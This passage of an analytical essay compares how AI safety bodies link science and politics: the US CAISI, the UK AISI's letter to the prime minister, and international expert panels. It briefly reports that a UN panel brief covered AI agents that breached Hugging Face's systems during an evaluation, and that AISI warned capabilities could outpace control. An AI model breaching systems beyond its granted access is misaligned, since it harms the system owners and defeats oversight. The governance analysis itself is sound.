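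President Trump also signed an executive order that June asking developers to submit advanced models voluntarily for government review 30 days before release, according to KEYT, a California television station. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought the order gave the center's work to a new group. The center would continue to evaluate models, but whether it could still publish the results was uncertain. OpenAI had called for a stronger center a week earlier, but this support from a major developer did not secure the center's position.

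The center's director, Chris Fall, then resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was to take over temporarily, according to a July report, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In August the White House decided to keep its framework for vetting models private and share it only with selected companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

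By November the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An Associated Press story published by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), described it as an independent division of the Commerce Department whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

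The American center therefore fits Guston's description less well than AISI does. Its private evaluations may still be useful to developers and officials, but outside scientists never see the results, so they cannot check or build on them. Politically, the center now answers partly to the White House as well as to the Commerce Department, and it has no accountability to scientists to balance this. Obernolte's bill could make the center harder to abolish, but that alone would not give scientists any authority over it.

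### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, by then prime minister. Burnham read two passages to a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office published the letter that afternoon.

*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passages, which concern the use of AI to build better AI. The directors wrote that there was evidence this was speeding up development, but that how far it would go was "highly uncertain". They also believed, with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would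 work for more powerful systems.

In these passages, AISI assesses a risk and says how confident it is. Burnham used the assessment politically, presenting four principles for an international agreement that he hoped to reach during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", which is more definite than the directors' wording. The letter is a fairly pure boundary object, because AISI could use it to record its uncertainty and Burnham could use it to justify a policy.

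It is less clear from the letter who influenced whom. Burnham had received it only a day before the hearing, and by then he had spoken to company leaders and promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The letter may have changed his mind, or it may have given expert backing to a decision he had largely made.

The announcement also widened AISI's role. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to companies and other countries. An institute that drafts standards for a government to negotiate over is managing hybrids in Miller's sense, because the standards combine technical judgments with values. This may give AISI's science more influence, but other governments could reasonably ask whether its standards also serve British interests.

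### Legal powers or a wider mission

In November 2024, Kyle proposed making the developers' voluntary agreements legally binding and turning AISI into an arm's-length body, with more distance from ministers. Two years later, AISI was still part of a department and still relied on goodwill. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, has since proposed a bill that, according to Jones, would outlaw work on superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to track and limit systems that might lead to it. Burnham's principles include checks by independent experts, who might work inside the companies. Narayan has promised to "legislate wherever necessary". *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as such calls grow louder.

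The access dispute is the best argument for legal powers, because AISI could not compel a developer to share a model it had held back. But the dispute also shows how such powers might fail. If British law required a company to hand over a model and Washington told it not to, the company might delay its British release. Legal powers could also make companies less cooperative. AISI tested Mythos 5 with Anthropic's safeguards disabled, but a company that saw AISI as a regulator might provide only what the law required. Legal powers might be worth having despite these drawbacks, since voluntary access is least reliable when a developer or its government has something to hide. Greater distance from ministers would have a separate benefit, but AISI would still need a scientific body with real authority over it to satisfy Guston's third criterion.

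Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British firms become trusted AI testers, with Inspect as their common tool, and that it set testing requirements for critical infrastructure. A national accreditation service could then certify firms that met those requirements. They also want AISI to do more research on verification, or ways to check claims about how a developer built and tested a system. They think its independence from both AI superpowers would make it an honest broker.

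This plan would give AISI useful work that no foreign government could stop by withholding a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, and acknowledge that the first part of the plan goes beyond its current remit as a security research body. AISI could also have a conflict of interest if it both helped build a British testing industry and set the industry's standards, because it might then hesitate to report that the industry's tests did not work.

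## Do expert panels on AI connect science and politics in the same way?

An AI safety institute runs its own tests, while an expert panel assesses research others have already done. A panel can therefore keep working when a developer withholds a model. But a panel's main product is a report, and readers who cannot check hundreds of references tend to judge it by who chose the authors and who approved the text.

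### How governments approve a climate report

Proposals for a panel on AI often start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes its procedure. Governments help set the scope of each report, and governments and other organizations nominate experts. A bureau picks the authors from the nominees, considering region, gender and discipline as well as expertise. The authors try to reach agreement through discussion rather than by voting. If they cannot agree, they report the uncertainty in standard terms tied to a scale of likelihoods. Outside reviewers comment on several drafts.

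Governments edit the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto a change that misrepresents the evidence. Because each side can block the other's wording, the IPCC comes close to meeting Guston's third criterion, accountability to both science and politics. It doesn't fully meet it because the scientists with the veto are part of the IPCC, not an outside authority that judges it.

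Line-by-line approval makes a report harder for governments to disown, because their delegates have already had the chance to object to its findings. Once governments have endorsed the summary, they should not reopen its contents in the UN climate negotiations. But approval is slow. Oweke reports in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. AI changes too fast for a cycle that long. In its July 2026 report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double at least ten times in a six-year cycle.

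Seeking consensus may also distort a report's content. Bommasani relays the criticism that IPCC authors focus on expected outcomes, where they can agree on numbers, and play down extreme ones. This would be a serious fault in a report on AI, because experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, explains in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that he took the IPCC as an inspiration, but he did not copy its approval procedure. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in February 2026.

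More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers for the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. The published list includes China but not the United States. The advisers gave "technical feedback only", and a writing team of more than 30 people decided how to use it. Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reviewed a draft, but they had no more power over the text than the governments did. Yoshua Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report.

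Britain has more influence than other countries over how the project runs. Nine of the fourteen people in the secretariat work for AISI, and the other five for Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. There is no sign that AISI's staff steered the conclusions, but the report assesses safety testing, which is their employer's main work.

The second edition covers only risks that arise from the most advanced AI. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered, partly because the UN panel was going to deal with broader concerns. This was a reasonable division of labor, but it meant that a report with a British secretariat dropped bias a year after British ministers had told AISI not to focus on it. The writers say they made the change after extensive consultation, and the timing alone does not show that ministers influenced the decision.

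People with different aims have used the report, as one would expect of a boundary object. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote a foreword that connected the report with trust and prosperity, and an Indian minister wrote another that stressed fair access to computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cited the first edition in support of a treaty that would let inspectors halt dangerous AI development. These uses do not show that any government changed a policy because of the report.

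### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 experts to assess non-military AI. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of the more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. In March, the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. According to the panel's *FAQ*, its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

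The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting, warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. On 21 September it published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, with a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief dealt with AI agents that had breached the systems of the company Hugging Face that summer during an evaluation by OpenAI. The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027.

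Bengio leads both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

The panel timed its July report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva the following week. The resolution does not require governments to respond, and presenting a report to them does not prove that they used it. The General Assembly does have some power over the panel, and scientists have no comparable power. The Assembly can hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year, and when it reviews the UN's digital agreements in 2027, it may decide whether the panel continues.

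Voluntary contributions pay for much of the panel's work. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, list the funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which they describe as rooted in technology wealth. They criticize the July report for omitting the amounts, any conditions and members' declarations of interests, but do not regard this as evidence that anyone has captured the panel. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel was close to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Publishing the declarations would let readers judge such allegations.

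Even a panel that avoids recommendations makes choices with political consequences. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI describes what machines do and leaves out the people who design and train them. He fears that governments will copy the definition into policies that then overlook those people. The omission may matter less than he suggests, because the panel states elsewhere in the report that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm, although a definition is easier to copy than a remark deep in the text.

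### The EU scientific panel

The panel under the EU AI Act of 2024 exists mainly to advise a regulator. Under Article 68, the European Commission selects the panel's experts, who must be independent of AI developers, take no instructions and publish their declarations of interests. They support the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

Under Article 90, the experts can send the office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" category. As Scholefield and colleagues note, the Act places models in this category if developers used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train them. After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to request information or evaluate the model, but does not have to.

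An alert could work well as a boundary object, because scientists could use it to record a danger and officials could use it to justify an investigation. It also gives these experts a more direct way to prompt government action than the other two bodies have. But the Commission chooses the experts, receives their advice and decides what to do about it, so they are formally accountable only to the Commission.

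| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Governments and international organizations nominate advisers; Bengio leads the writers | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission |
| Who pays or provides staff? | AISI and Mila provide the secretariat | Three governments and a private fund; UN bodies provide the secretariat | The AI Office gives support; member states may owe fees for advice |
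| Who writes? | More than 30 experts | The 40 members | The selected experts |
| Who can change the text? | The writers and the chair | The members | The experts, who take no instructions |
| Must anyone respond? | No | No | No, but the Commission may act on an alert |
| Makes things both sides can use? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the form of alerts |
| Involves people from both sides? | Yes, though officials do not write | Yes, mainly through its secretariat | Partly, through its work with the AI Office |
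| Answers to both sides? | No | To governments only | To the Commission only |

### Approval or distance

The countries that negotiated the UN panel disagreed about how much influence governments should have over it. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, reports that the bloc wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel that might let governments influence the panel. The resolution left most procedures open, so the panel itself has to write rules that a plenary of governments would set at the IPCC.

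Each side had a good argument. Most countries cannot test an advanced model themselves, and they have reason to distrust a report they had no say in, especially one funded partly by rich governments. But a panel that needed every government's approval could hardly have published a brief on the Hugging Face breach in the same season. A government whose companies featured in such a brief could have delayed it or weakened its wording.

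The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could amend and approve the report, in each case by a two-thirds majority if necessary. No single country could block a finding, but a large enough group could still rewrite one. Preventing that would require something like the IPCC scientists' veto.

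The panel still has ties to technology companies and UN agencies, even though governments are kept away from its text. According to Oweke, four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies, although governments had been unwilling to give it the secretariat because UN agencies compete for money and mandates. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work because the office has its own policy aims.

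The UN panel has shown that an expert panel can work faster when it keeps its distance from governments. It is too early to tell whether governments will accept its findings, and the IPCC earned its authority over decades and six assessments.

### A conference instead of a panel

Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, organize scientific consensus on AI policy without government involvement. He distinguished building consensus from synthesizing evidence, which he thought the International AI Safety Report already did well. He wrote before the UN panel had formed.

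Bommasani's modest suggestions were a working group that would meet throughout the year, a trial category for papers that try to settle policy questions, and debates with surveys of attendees before and after. The group might begin with narrow questions, such as which tests of AI models are reliable, or whether the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to its risk. He answered the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by saying that climate scientists had once disagreed fiercely too, and that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure things.

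NeurIPS would not be a boundary organization under this plan, because it would have no political principal and few participating officials. A NeurIPS group might still provide what AISI and the UN panel both lack, an organized scientific community with the standing to judge their work. But the conference relies heavily on money from the AI industry and has industry researchers among its leaders. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this. They may not be enough, since a reviewer can step aside from one paper more easily than a conference can do without its sponsors.

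### Votes on saccharin

Guston drew his recommendations for expert advice from a study of the US government's Report on Carcinogens. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin after a Canadian study found that it caused bladder cancer in rats. Consumers protested, scientific bodies gave Congress conflicting advice, and Congress suspended the ban. The next year it ordered a regular list of substances known or reasonably expected to cause cancer in people.

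Guston's *Institutional Design for Socially Robust Knowledge* describes how the National Toxicology Program compiles this list. Two committees of government scientists review each substance. In 1995 the program added a third committee, which meets in public and includes experts from universities, industry and labor. Each committee votes, and officials make the final decision. When an industry group asked the program to remove saccharin from the list, the government committees voted 7–3 and 6–2 to do so. The outside experts voted 4–3 to keep it, and the program's executive committee then voted 6–3 to remove it. The edition published in 2000 did not include saccharin.

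Guston argues that the split votes gave officials more information than an agreed statement would have, because they showed how uncertain the evidence was. They also made individual experts accountable. He tallied the outside committee's votes on all substances and found that industry members were less protective than the majority in 7 of 41 votes and more protective in one. The labor member was more protective than the majority in 3 of 21 votes and never less. Guston recommends balanced membership, clear rules for judging evidence, several sources of advice, and open voting.

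The AI panels have broad membership, but they fall short on rules for evidence and on voting. The toxicology program's reviewers could use only peer-reviewed research. Bommasani notes that the International AI Safety Report let its authors judge the quality of each source. That is sensible when AI changes faster than journals can publish, but readers have to trust the authors more. The UN panel's July report claimed "broad consensus" and added that no member had to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that this hides disagreements the panel was supposed to document. A recorded vote on the main findings would show these disagreements.

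Voting works best on a question with a few fixed answers, such as whether to list a chemical. A panel could not sensibly vote on every paragraph of a survey of AI. Experts may also vote for reasons outside the rules. One member who voted to keep saccharin on the list said that removing it would weigh on his conscience if that proved to be a mistake. A published record helps outsiders notice such reasons, but it could also discourage an expert who works for an AI developer from voting against the company's interests.
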